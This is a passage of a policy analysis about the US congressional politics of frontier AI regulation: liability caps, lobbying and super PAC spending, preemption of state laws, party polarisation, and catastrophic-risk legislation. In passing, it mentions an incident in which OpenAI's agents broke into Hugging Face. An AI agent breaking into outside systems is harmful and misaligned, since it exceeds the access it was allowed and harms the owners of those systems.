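Congress has extended Price-Anderson five times, most recently in 2024, when it added 40 years, to the end of 2065. In *Long-term Extension of Price-Anderson Needed to Advance Clean Energy Tech*, the Nuclear Energy Institute had welcomed a bill from one Republican and two Democratic senators that would have added 20 years.

Congress can pass a lasting law about a dangerous industry, but this one was client politics, passed because the industry wanted it. It doesn't show that Congress would restrain reactor owners against their will. Owners also accepted federal licences, inspections and compulsory insurance, but they had little choice, because they couldn't legally run a reactor without a licence and wouldn't build one without the cap. AI companies have already built their products and are selling them, so Congress has less to offer them.

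Cristian Trout, an independent researcher, thinks a similar bargain could still work. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes making frontier developers liable for catastrophes whether or not they were careless, capping that liability and requiring them to insure against it. The cap need not encourage recklessness, because bankruptcy already limits how much a company can pay, and Trout would set the cap well above that limit. He also expects the most successful developers to be those that most underestimate the danger, and an annual premium would make them pay for some of it in advance.

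Insurers might then act as private inspectors, as they do in nuclear power. After Three Mile Island, reactor owners set up their own safety body, partly because an accident at one company would hurt the others. Trout notes that this body once got a utility's top two executives removed by sharing warnings they had ignored.

The price has to depend on the risk, though. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out that the government used to base the fee for its guarantee on a reactor's power output, which gave owners no reason to run their reactors more carefully. For AI, he suggests basing fees on experts' estimates of the risk. Those estimates would vary at least as much as the ones for nuclear accidents, and after the very worst disasters there might be no insurer or government left to pay.

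A cap on liability is also worth little to a company that doesn't expect to be sued. If Congress passed one of the liability bills now before it, AI companies might start asking for a cap, and Congress could require safety duties in return.

### Does cost to industry predict which AI rules pass?

Wilson's theory implies that AI measures should fail more often when they cost the industry more. An appendix to *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly about using language models to simulate policymaking, includes a small test of this. It scores 11 real measures for public concern and rates their cost to industry. Five of the six measures with low or medium costs passed. The only one of the five high-cost measures to pass was a set of transparency rules for general-purpose AI, evidently in the European Union.

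If cost made no difference, a split at least this lopsided in the expected direction would still turn up about once in 15 tries. The method has worse problems than the sample size. Le and colleagues rated the costs themselves after the outcomes were known, and they don't explain why they chose these 11 measures. They name no poll for some of the public concern scores. They also count voluntary commitments by companies as a failure in this test, though elsewhere in the same appendix they describe such commitments as adopted but toothless.

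The test also can't separate the effect of cost from that of public concern. The three measures against the harms that worried the public most, such as bans on AI-generated intimate images, cost the industry little. None of the 11 measures combined high concern with high cost, as frontier AI rules now before Congress do.

### What the companies spent

Direct lobbying is the cheaper part of the industry's effort. According to their federal disclosures, OpenAI spent $1.76 million on lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic spent $720,000, up from $280,000. Both spent more in 2025. Meta's total for 2024 was about $24 million, but that covered all its federal lobbying, not just AI.

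Election spending was much larger. It went mostly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Two rival networks dominated. Leading the Future wants to replace state rules with light federal ones. Public First wants stricter oversight. Its founders are two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Meta set up a third group to oppose state rules.

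The figures below come mainly from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The fundraising totals are from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, published before the vote.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Anthropic, which gave about half |
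| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, a Daily Caller News Foundation summary of reporting by WIRED and others. They included Darline Graham, a Republican senator in strongly Republican South Carolina. NDTV Profit reports that the network spent more than $4.1 million on her. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* gives a figure of $4.8 million, which includes money from a closely linked group.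 Public First also backed several Republicans who lost. Because Democrats did so well that year, neither side's results are much evidence about AI.

Both networks concentrated on primaries, where fewer people vote and spending has more effect. Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on them, about half its total, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. The most expensive fight was over Bores, the state legislator behind New York's RAISE Act, who was running for a House seat in Manhattan. He lost even though Public First spent nearly twice as much on his side.

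The defeat may still have served Leading the Future's purpose. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, told WIRED that Leading the Future wanted to scare legislators away from AI safety. If legislators are too afraid to introduce a bill, no count of wins and losses will include it. But the threat doesn't always work. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote sweeping state AI laws, won House seats with Public First's help.

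One of Leading the Future's first advertisements praised a Texas candidate, Chris Gober, as a Trump conservative and never mentioned AI directly. Culpepper's theory of quiet politics would predict this.

### Preemption as the price of a federal law

The industry most wants Congress to give it relief from state laws. Leading the Future (2025) says it supports candidates who favour a "consistent national regulatory framework". It backed one such candidate, Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's Republican sponsor, in his June primary as a proven "legislative champion", according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. Two days after that primary, he and Lori Trahan released their draft, which would have preempted state AI laws for three years, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*.

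Few states have laws on frontier models so far, and a developer can mostly satisfy both California's and New York's by following the stricter one on each point. Companies argue that they can't follow 50 different rulebooks, but for now preemption would mainly protect them from stricter laws that states haven't written yet.

In Wilson's terms, this brings two kinds of politics into one bill. The safety duties put costs on a few companies, and preemption gives the same companies a large benefit. A sponsor can use preemption to win support for the safety duties, much as Congress used the liability cap in 1957. The nuclear industry also got a single safety regulator. In 1983 the Supreme Court confirmed that only the federal government may regulate the radiation safety of reactors, although states can still refuse a plant on economic grounds.

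States and safety groups resist federal preemption because they might give up working laws for the promise of a federal safety office. Preemption needs no staff or budget, but the office would need both, and the asteroid programme shows how long an office can go without them. In September, 20 organisations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, wrote to the Senate asking for a federal floor that states could build on and warning against trading strong state laws for weaker national ones.

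A floor would remove most of what the companies hope to gain. If states can always go further, a company gets new federal duties and still has to watch 50 legislatures. Trahan's November outline takes this approach, so it should please the safety groups and lose her much of the industry's support. A temporary ban on state laws, like the three-year ban in the June draft, is a possible compromise. States would get their powers back if the federal system failed, and companies would have to return to Congress for an extension, as reactor owners did.

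### What companies say and what they lobby for

AI executives have asked for regulation for years, but their responses to particular bills matter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that a federal agency should license the most powerful models. In 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed, and said such rules should be federal. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous. By September 2026 OpenAI was calling for mandatory national rules.

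Meanwhile OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was helping to fund Leading the Future. The money came from him and his wife, not OpenAI, and he reportedly backed out of giving another $25 million in September. Even so, a legislator who hears the company ask for rules and sees its president pay to defeat a lawmaker who wrote some has good reason to doubt the request. A company also gives up nothing by asking for a federal law while opposing state ones, as long as Congress doesn't pass one.

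Anthropic's record is more consistent. It endorsed California's SB 53 before the governor signed it, opposed the ten-year moratorium on state laws, and gave about $40 million to Public First. In June it wrote that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", but the draft bill it circulated in October would override some state laws, including California's, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The two positions are compatible only if the draft counts as a strong law. Bullock, the legal scholar who criticised the June draft, called the October draft "pretty reasonable" and better than anything other leading developers had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

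Anthropic might also profit from regulation. It already does much of what these bills require, so complying would cost its less careful rivals more. That doesn't make the rules bad, and a divided industry is easier to regulate. DuPont's support for limits on CFCs was useful even though the company hoped to sell the replacements.

### China and small developers

Opponents of strict rules say they would slow American companies and let China overtake them. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* attributes this argument to critics of the candidates Leading the Future opposed. Nuclear power raised a similar worry in the 1950s, when Britain and the Soviet Union had reactors supplying electricity before the United States had a full-scale commercial plant. Congress responded by limiting the industry's liability, but it kept the licensing system.

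The strength of the argument depends on what a law requires. Publishing a safety plan or hiring an auditor would hardly slow a company that spends billions of dollars on AI. But a long ban on training new models could let a foreign competitor catch up, unless other countries accepted the same limits. Voters seem willing to accept some delay. In a September 2025 Gallup poll that Gold cites, 80 percent of adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development.

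The other common complaint is that regulation favours big companies, as does any cost that doesn't grow with a company's size. A compliance cost of $5 million a year would be 10 percent of revenue for a company earning $50 million, but only 0.1 percent for one earning $5 billion. Trout accepts that liability and compulsory insurance would make it harder for new companies to enter the market.

The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this problem, because its duties increase with a company's size. A start-up that can't afford a training run of roughly $140 million would have no duties, and only much richer companies would need an outside auditor. But as computing gets cheaper, more small companies will cross the computing threshold unless Commerce raises it.

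Large developers also run a risk without a statute. In June, for example, the administration made Anthropic withdraw two models. A company that expects the government to intervene anyway may prefer the FRONTIER Act's emergency procedure to none, even without preemption.

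## Whether the parties have taken sides

Even if some AI companies would accept a federal law, enough members of Congress have to vote for it. A bill with one sponsor from each party looks the same on paper whatever the parties think of it, but it can come out of three quite different situations:

- the leaders of both parties support the measure, or at least don't mind it;
- neither party has a position, so members can follow their own interests;
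- a faction of each party supports the measure against the wishes of its own leaders.

The parties nearly agree on asteroid defence. Presidents have proposed cutting its funding, but neither party campaigns against looking for asteroids, and the House science committee's leaders sponsor the NASA bill together. Neither party has much of a position on screening DNA orders. The politics of frontier AI in 2026 look most like a coalition of factions, though that description fits Republicans better than Democrats. Republican sponsors of AI safety bills are defying their president. Democratic leaders mostly favour some kind of regulation but haven't chosen one.

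Whether a party has taken a side matters because the majority party's leaders largely decide which bills get a vote on the House floor. If they support a bill, it can pass in an afternoon. If they have no position, its sponsor has to persuade them to make time for it. If they oppose it, it can fail to get a vote even when most members support it. In September 2026 Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI testing bill. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, had signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before it left for six weeks.

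*Minority Party Capacity in Congress* cites research that majority parties often can't control the House floor agenda. Members can force a vote if 218 of them sign a discharge petition. In November 2025 four Republicans joined every Democrat to force a vote, which Speaker Johnson had resisted, on releasing the government's files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Once President Trump dropped his opposition, the bill passed by 427 votes to 1. So a few rebels can force a vote if the other party is united, but it took them months, and nobody has done it for an AI safety bill.

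### How often laws have support from both parties

Most laws that Congress enacts have support from both parties. The fullest evidence is in *The Limits of Party* (2020), a book by the political scientists James Curry and Frances Lee. In an earlier article, *Non-Party Government* (2019), they examined passage votes on bills that became law between 1973 and 2016. They used each chamber's first vote on a bill instead of the vote on the final compromise, which usually attracts more support, so their method was biased towards finding party conflict. They still found that lawmaking was about as bipartisan in recent Congresses as in the 1970s. According to the Niskanen Center's *Unified or divided government*, roughly 90 percent of laws still pass the House with majorities of both parties in favour.

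These figures cover only bills that became law. They show that a successful AI law would probably have votes from both parties, but not that a bill with sponsors from both parties is likely to succeed. Because many laws are minor, Curry and Lee looked separately at landmark laws and found that most of those had substantial bipartisan support too.

They also listed what majority parties set out to do and checked what happened. They drew the list from leaders' opening speeches and from the bill numbers that each chamber reserves for its leaders. Of 254 priorities between 1985 and 2016, the majority clearly achieved only 10, or 4 percent, without help from the minority party or its top leaders, according to the University of Maryland, where Lee was then a professor.

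Curry and Lee (2022), in *One Obstacle among Many*, extended the list to 284 priorities through 2020. They compared unified government, when one party holds the House, the Senate and the presidency, with divided government:

| Outcome for the majority party | Unified government (69 items) | Divided government (215 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Most of what it wanted | 35% | 15% |
| Some of what it wanted | 22% | 34% |
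| Nothing | 43% | 51% |

Outright failure was only slightly more common under divided government, and the difference could be due to chance. Clear wins were less than half as common, and compromises were about one and a half times as common. The researchers themselves coded the outcomes from news coverage, and parties may promise less when they know they will have to bargain. But the table suggests that divided government changes what a law contains more than whether Congress passes one.

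Majority parties failed more often because their own members couldn't agree than because of the Senate's 60-vote rule. That is a bad sign for a party that contains both supporters of a ban on superintelligence and supporters of annual audits.

### What happens when a president takes a stand

A president can make a technical subject partisan by taking a position on it. Lee made this case in *Beyond Ideology* (2009), using a database of about 8,600 Senate votes from 1981 to 2004. Nearly 4,000 of them concerned matters with no obvious connection to left or right, such as space exploration. According to Ezra Klein in The New Yorker in 2012, those votes split along party lines about a third of the time when the president wasn't involved and more than half the time when he was.

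Lee's explanation, which resembles the "Secret Congress" argument, is that the other party doesn't want to give the president a victory, even on something like a Mars mission. Presidents may also choose to get involved in subjects that are already contentious, which would make their involvement look more divisive than it is. Lee reduced this problem by looking separately at subjects without an ideological side, but she couldn't eliminate it because she couldn't assign presidents to issues at random.

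A president's involvement doesn't always split Congress. The NASA law of 2005 that set the asteroid goal also endorsed George W. Bush's plan to return astronauts to the Moon, and it passed with little opposition. President Biden supported three large laws from 2021 and 2022, on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns, that passed with votes from both parties. Solender cites all three and connects them to the crises of those years.

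The president wants fewer rules on AI, so Lee's finding suggests that Republicans will become less willing to support binding rules, while Democrats will have another reason to support them.

### How climate change became partisan

Climate change is the usual example of how a technical risk can become partisan. In 1998 Gallup asked Americans whether the effects of global warming had already begun, and just under half of both Republicans and Democrats said yes. By 2008 the share was 76 percent among Democrats and about 41 percent among Republicans. The gap on this question opened because Democrats became much more convinced, while Republican opinion hardly moved.

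Congress divided too. These are four of the main votes on cutting greenhouse gases:

| Year | Measure | Result | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Climate Stewardship Act | Failed in the Senate, 43–55 | 6 |
| 2009 | Waxman–Markey cap-and-trade bill | Passed the House, 219–212 | 8 |
| 2022 | Inflation Reduction Act | Passed the Senate, 51–50 | 0 |
| 2022 | Kigali Amendment on refrigerant gases | Approved by the Senate, 69–27 | 21 |

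John McCain, a Republican senator, co-wrote the 2003 climate bill. In 2022, no Republican in either chamber voted for the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history. However, the two bills differed in much more than their aims, and the 2022 act also dealt with taxes and drug prices.

One explanation is that voters followed their leaders. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty on greenhouse gases, in 1998, and Al Gore, the Democratic vice president, became the best-known advocate of action. Bush rejected the treaty in 2001. In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), the political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula found that news coverage carried many messages about climate change from Democratic politicians, and argued that these provoked a backlash among Republicans. If they are right, a prominent Democratic campaign can reduce Republican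 support even if Republican leaders say little against it.

Others blame industry. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway described how a small group of scientists, with help from conservative think tanks and industry, spread doubt about the evidence. Fossil fuel companies and their allies began lobbying against limits in about 1989, almost a decade before the gap in Gallup's poll opened. A campaign can take years to work, so the lobbying may still have contributed, but by itself it doesn't explain the timing very well.

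A third possibility is that people judge a danger partly by the proposed remedy. In *Solution Aversion*, the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay (2014) gave Republicans the same scientific forecast of rising temperatures with different policies attached. Only 22 percent agreed with the forecast when the remedy was government regulation, compared with 55 percent when it was a free-market policy. The result suggests that a remedy can affect people's beliefs about the danger, but an experiment on individuals reading short texts can't show why a whole party changed over twenty years.

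The ozone case fits all three explanations, so it does not help to choose between them. Ronald Reagan, a Republican president who disliked regulation, backed the Montreal Protocol. The largest CFC producer came to support controls. The remedy affected a short list of chemicals rather than the whole energy system.

The Kigali Amendment is a more encouraging case because it shows that a narrow measure can pass with votes from both parties even when the wider subject is partisan. It extended the Montreal Protocol to gases that had replaced CFCs but warm the climate. Twenty-one Republican senators voted for it, six weeks after all of them had opposed the Inflation Reduction Act. American manufacturers wanted the amendment because they already made substitutes for those gases.

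### What voters and local officials think about AI

Ordinary Republicans and Democrats were about equally worried about AI in 2025. In a Pew Research Center survey that June, half of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats said "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them more concerned than excited, rather than the reverse or equally both. In a Gallup poll that September, 80 percent of adults wanted to keep AI safety rules even if it meant slower development, including 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans.

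The parties differed more over who should regulate AI. In another Pew survey in 2025, 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. The most likely reason is that a Republican was president, in which case the gap will reverse under a Democratic president.

These answers all came before the incidents of 2026 and before Trump dismissed fears of AI as a hoax, so they can't show whether Republican voters have followed him. One later figure suggests that voters don't yet see AI as either party's issue. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, cites midterm polling in which 43 percent of voters trusted neither party to manage AI properly. The figure comes from a press release by members of Congress who want to work across party lines, so they had a reason to pick it.

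An older survey shows how quickly politicians' opinions can change. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, asked elected county, city and township officials whether they agreed that "AI should be regulated by the government". They surveyed 524 officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT:

| Officials who agreed | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
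|---|---|---|---|
| All | 56% | 74% | +18 points |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% | +9 |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% | +25 |

The gap between the parties halved in a year, from 32 points to 16. With about 500 people in each survey, sampling error is very unlikely to explain the overall rise. Hatz and colleagues can't rule out influences other than ChatGPT, and an official risks nothing by agreeing that the government should regulate AI. More than half of the officials surveyed didn't expect to make any decisions about AI in the next few years. They also answered before national leaders had taken clear positions, so the survey is best read as a record of what Republican officials thought without guidance from those leaders.

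The Republican and Democratic officials gave similar answers on most of AI's risks and benefits, but Democrats were consistently more supportive of particular rules. Campbell and Kay would expect this pattern, and it means agreement about the danger could break down once a bill proposes a remedy.

### Republicans against the White House

Trump made his position much clearer in September 2026. In the post on his social network that Solender reported, he wrote that AI "will not be stopped" during his term and called the idea of it taking over the world and destroying humanity "a HOAX". He compared the idea with the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election and with his own impeachments. He has also called climate change a hoax. Johnson was milder, saying that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with burdensome rules.

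The White House doesn't oppose every federal law on AI. In March it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Two weeks after the hoax post, Trump signed the voluntary accord with six companies, which includes a promise of outside auditors. He objects mainly to anything that might slow the industry down, and the Republican bills vary considerably in how much they would slow it.

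Hawley has departed furthest from the president's position by proposing compulsory federal testing. He and Blumenthal wrote in their September letter that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". On 10 November Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced a similar proposal, the American AI Security Act, which would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to certain models before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the agency would have 30 days to examine whether a model could help with cyberattacks and weapons, and could take another 30. A company would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed the deadline.

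Lawler's bill contradicts Trump's June executive order, which uses the same 30 days but makes the review voluntary and explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing. The two differ on whether a company may refuse, but both provide for the government to look at dangerous models, so the disagreement is narrower than the president's language suggests.

Republicans in the states have been more willing to defy the administration. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws. One of them was Doug Fiefia, whose Utah bill the White House had called unfixable in February. Broadband Breakfast reports that he also runs a national task force on state AI policy with a Vermont Democrat. Opposing a federal freeze is easy for state legislators because it protects their own powers, so the letter doesn't mean that all 203 want strict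 rules.

### Democrats between a ban and federal standards

Democrats disagree about how strictly to regulate AI. Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence permanently, and told the Senate in early December that AI development should be treated as a national emergency, according to AP. Greg Casar and Ro Khanna support the ban in the House. Most of the party's other proposals would allow companies to keep building better models but require them to test, report and submit to audits.

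The dispute over state law again divides supporters of federal standards. House Democrats rejected Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte's June draft within hours of its release, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Ted Lieu would reject any bill that stops states from going further, and Broadband Breakfast reports that he is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure that would let states go further. The same party will need to give attention to his Kill Switch Act, the FRONTIER Act and this new bill in the same year.

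These divisions are smaller than they look, because someone who wants a ban can also vote for audits. The split could defeat a bill only if Casar and Khanna rejected audits as inadequate. The greater difficulty is likely to come when party leaders decide how much to concede to Republicans. A bill weak enough for the Senate and the president to accept may lose the left of the party, and Curry and Lee's research suggests that majority parties often fail at this point.

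### The midterms and the new caucus

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. By 1 December they had at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173 in the House, and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Before the election, Republicans held the House by 218 seats to 212 and the Senate by 53 to 47. Financial Express' *US Midterms 2026* (2026) attributes the change to living costs, tariffs and the war with Iran; AI wasn't the main reason.

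From January the obstacle to AI legislation moves. Democratic leaders will control the House floor, so a Republican Speaker will no longer be able to keep a bill off it. But the Senate's 60-vote rule means that Democrats will need at least four Republicans there, and Trump can veto whatever passes. To override him, two-thirds of each chamber would have to vote against the president:

*House: 290 − 259 = 31 Republicans; Senate: 67 − 56 = 11 Republicans*

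These counts assume that every Democrat votes in favour, including those who think a bill too weak. It is easy to imagine four Republican senators joining them, since Hawley is already one. Eleven would be unusual, and 31 House Republicans would be close to a fifth of the party's members there. In practice, then, a frontier AI law before 2029 needs Trump to sign it or at least not to oppose it.

A group of House members is trying to keep the issue from becoming partisan. On 19 November they launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Its co-chairs are George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) lists another 26 founding members, and Smalley counts seven Republicans among them. With the co-chairs,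 the caucus has 21 Democrats and eight Republicans, or about 10 percent of House Democrats and under 4 percent of House Republicans in the outgoing Congress.

The caucus plans to endorse existing bills with sponsors from both parties, write new ones, and bring in developers and outside experts to brief members after a serious incident. Whitesides said that doing nothing and banning AI are not the only options. But a caucus is an informal group that can't hold votes on bills or order companies to produce documents, and joining one commits a member to very little.

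Three of the eight Republican members are from Utah, where the White House had helped to stop Fiefia's bill nine months earlier. One of the three, Blake Moore, has served in the House Republican leadership, so not all the members are outsiders. The Democrats include Casar and Khanna, who want to ban superintelligence, as well as Trahan and Lieu. Obernolte also joined, on the day Trahan published her rewrite of the FRONTIER Act without his agreement.

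Politico reports that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte. Before the election she needed a Republican to have any hope of a vote, but in the new Congress she can pass a bill through the House with Democrats alone, and her rewrite would probably please more of them than the version Obernolte signed. She would still need four Republican senators and the president, and a bill without a Republican author will be easier for all of them to dismiss. If the rewrite passed the House but failed in the Senate, it would also give members of both parties their first recorded vote on frontier AI, probably along party lines.

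### Will AI follow climate change?

One reason to expect AI to polarise the parties is that the president has compared fears about it with accusations against himself. Republicans who agree with Hawley will have to say so while a Democratic House investigates the administration. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote on election night that his party would "need to plant new forests for all of the subpoenas", according to Lau and colleagues. Hearings about AI companies will easily turn into hearings about Trump's dealings with them. If Merkley and Stecula are right about climate change, a loud Democratic campaign for AI safety could drive away some Republican voters who were already worried about AI. Any bill to create a new regulator also runs into the parties' much older disagreement over the size of government.

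Republican voters started out as worried about AI as Democrats, and no Republican region's economy depends on frontier AI companies the way West Virginia's depended on coal. The leading companies are mostly in California and disagree about regulation. Trump can't run again in 2028, and the next Republican nominee may see more votes in restraining AI than in defending it. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants compulsory audits, told AP that she saw "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress", partly because states are passing their own laws.

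Republican leaders have also gone against Trump on AI when China was involved. His administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to approved Chinese customers. After a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, both supported using the year-end defence bill to limit chip exports. Those limits concern a foreign rival, and the two parties have long found that easier to agree on than regulating an American company.

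The case for polarisation is stronger for the next two years, because the president has already taken a side and the other party has already won Congress. It is strongest for large bills that create a new regulator. It is weaker for narrow bills, such as those on incident reporting or security reviews of models that could help build weapons, which Republicans can defend as national security and some companies already accept. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested to AP that Democrats could try to fit their proposals to the White House's March framework, though he doubted they could do so and still satisfy their voters.

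The number of Republican sponsors will be an early sign of whether the parties have taken sides. All the current bills expire in January, so every Republican who sponsored one will have to decide whether to do so again, this time with Democrats in charge and the president's opinion on record.

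## Sponsors, committees and must-pass bills

Many bills on rare catastrophes fail without anyone opposing them. Members introduce about 15,000 bills in a typical two-year Congress and pass a few hundred, so even an uncontroversial bill can expire because nobody made time for it. To pass, a bill needs a member who keeps pushing it, a committee with authority over the subject, and a way onto the floor, often inside a larger bill. The asteroid survey had Representative George Brown to push it, the House science committee to handle it, and the NASA authorization bill to carry it to the floor.

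### How a law on global catastrophe passed

In June 2022 Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in the Senate. John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, co-sponsored it. The bill required the government to assess the risk of events that could seriously harm or destroy civilisation worldwide, and to plan how it would feed, shelter and protect Americans after a disaster.

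Peters chaired the Homeland Security Committee and Portman was its senior Republican, so the bill went to a committee that its own sponsors led. The committee approved it on 3 August, less than six weeks after its introduction. An identical House bill got no further than a subcommittee, according to LegiScan's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022).

The Senate never voted on the bill separately. Negotiators put a revised version into the defence authorization bill for fiscal 2023, which the House passed on 8 December by 350 votes to 80. Five days later the Senate committee reported the original bill, but by then this made little difference. The Senate passed the defence bill by 83 to 11 on 15 December, and President Biden signed it on 23 December. LegiScan still lists the original as "died in chamber", so anyone who counts only separate bills would record it as a failure,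 even though a revised version became law.

The text changed at each stage. U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) contains both the introduced version and the committee's rewrite:

| | Introduced | Committee version | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | The president, with a new committee of senior officials | The same | The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, the federal disaster agency, in consultation with other agencies |
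| Risk assessment | Once, within a year | Within a year, then every 10 years | As in the committee version |
| Report on keeping the government running | Within 180 days of the assessment | The same | Dropped |
| Plan to protect civilians | A national strategy within a year | An addition to each existing federal disaster plan, with no deadline | As in the committee version |
| Exercise to test the plan | Within a year of a separate implementation plan | Within a year of the additions | As in the committee version |
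| How AI appears | As "emerging technologies" | The same | The same |

The most important change was to who had to act, because a president can order the Pentagon, the health department and the intelligence agencies to contribute to a plan, while the head of FEMA mostly has to ask them.

Under the committee version, planners had to assume that state and local governments had largely stopped working and that the armed forces were too busy to help much. They also had to allow for failures in power, water, transport, hospitals and banking. But the committee removed the one-year deadline for the strategy.

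None of the versions names artificial intelligence. They list pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes and sudden climate change, then add accidental or deliberate threats from "emerging technologies". The sponsors were more direct in public. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Portman, Peters Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared* lists "AI systems gone awry" among the events for which the government was unprepared. The broad wording had the advantage of covering AI without starting an argument about it. It also let the department decide how much attention AI should get.

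### What the government did with it

The department gave the assessment to a research centre that the think tank RAND runs for it. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) came out in October 2024, about ten months after the deadline. It covered six hazards: asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, rapid climate change and AI. RAND concluded that the overall risk had been growing and would probably keep growing over the next decade, because of human activity rather than asteroids or volcanoes.

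RAND found that AI could make other catastrophes worse, for example by helping someone create a dangerous pathogen. AI could also destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure, and might eventually leave people unable to control their own institutions. But RAND could not estimate the danger as it could for asteroids, where craters and telescope surveys give some idea of the odds. It recommended more federal research to reduce the uncertainty.

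The assessment is already old for AI, whose leading models change every few months. It came out almost two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The law doesn't require another until the early 2030s, and a ten-year interval suits supervolcanoes much better than AI.

It is unclear whether the department has written the additions to its disaster plans or held the exercise. The committee version required the strategy to be public, apart from any classified part, so outsiders should be able to find it if it is finished. The missing deadline made delay easy. The exercise is due a year after the additions and the final report a year after the exercise, so neither can fall due until the department finishes the additions.

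In *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*, the Federation of American Scientists supported the bill, arguing that the government must regularly update and test its plans. It compared the $65 billion that the White House wanted for preventing the next pandemic with the more than $16 trillion in costs from COVID-19. The comparison is of little help in judging this law, because the law ordered studies and plans and, in the committee's text, authorised no money.

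### The cost of passing unnoticed

Portman and Peters got their catastrophe provisions into law through the defence bill, which avoided a separate vote. As a result, senators did not have to take a position on the provisions. The 83 who voted yes were approving an $858 billion defence programme, and the catastrophe provisions began nearly 1,300 pages into the text. Voting for the bill was not a public promise about global catastrophes that a constituent or reporter could later bring up.

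The bill's supporters didn't always use the same name for it. In its announcement, the committee called it the Global Catastrophic Risk Mitigation Act, while FAS called it the Global Catastrophic Risk Preparedness Act. Portman retired from Congress eleven days after the president signed it. Peters did not run for re-election in 2026 and leaves in January, so neither of the senators who wrote the law will be in Congress to ask about the plans.

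Still, a separate bill would probably not have passed in the last weeks of that Congress, and Portman would not be in the next one to try again. The asteroid goal also became law as a small part of a larger bill, and it eventually received substantial funding. But the asteroid law set a numerical target, so anyone can calculate how far NASA has fallen short. There is no comparable way to measure how much of a catastrophe strategy the government has completed.

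### Space weather got through without a larger bill

Small measures sometimes pass without being attached to a larger bill. In October 2020 President Trump signed the PROSWIFT Act, a standalone law on solar storms, which can damage satellites and power grids. A storm in 1989 blacked out Quebec for about nine hours, and a much stronger one could do far more damage.

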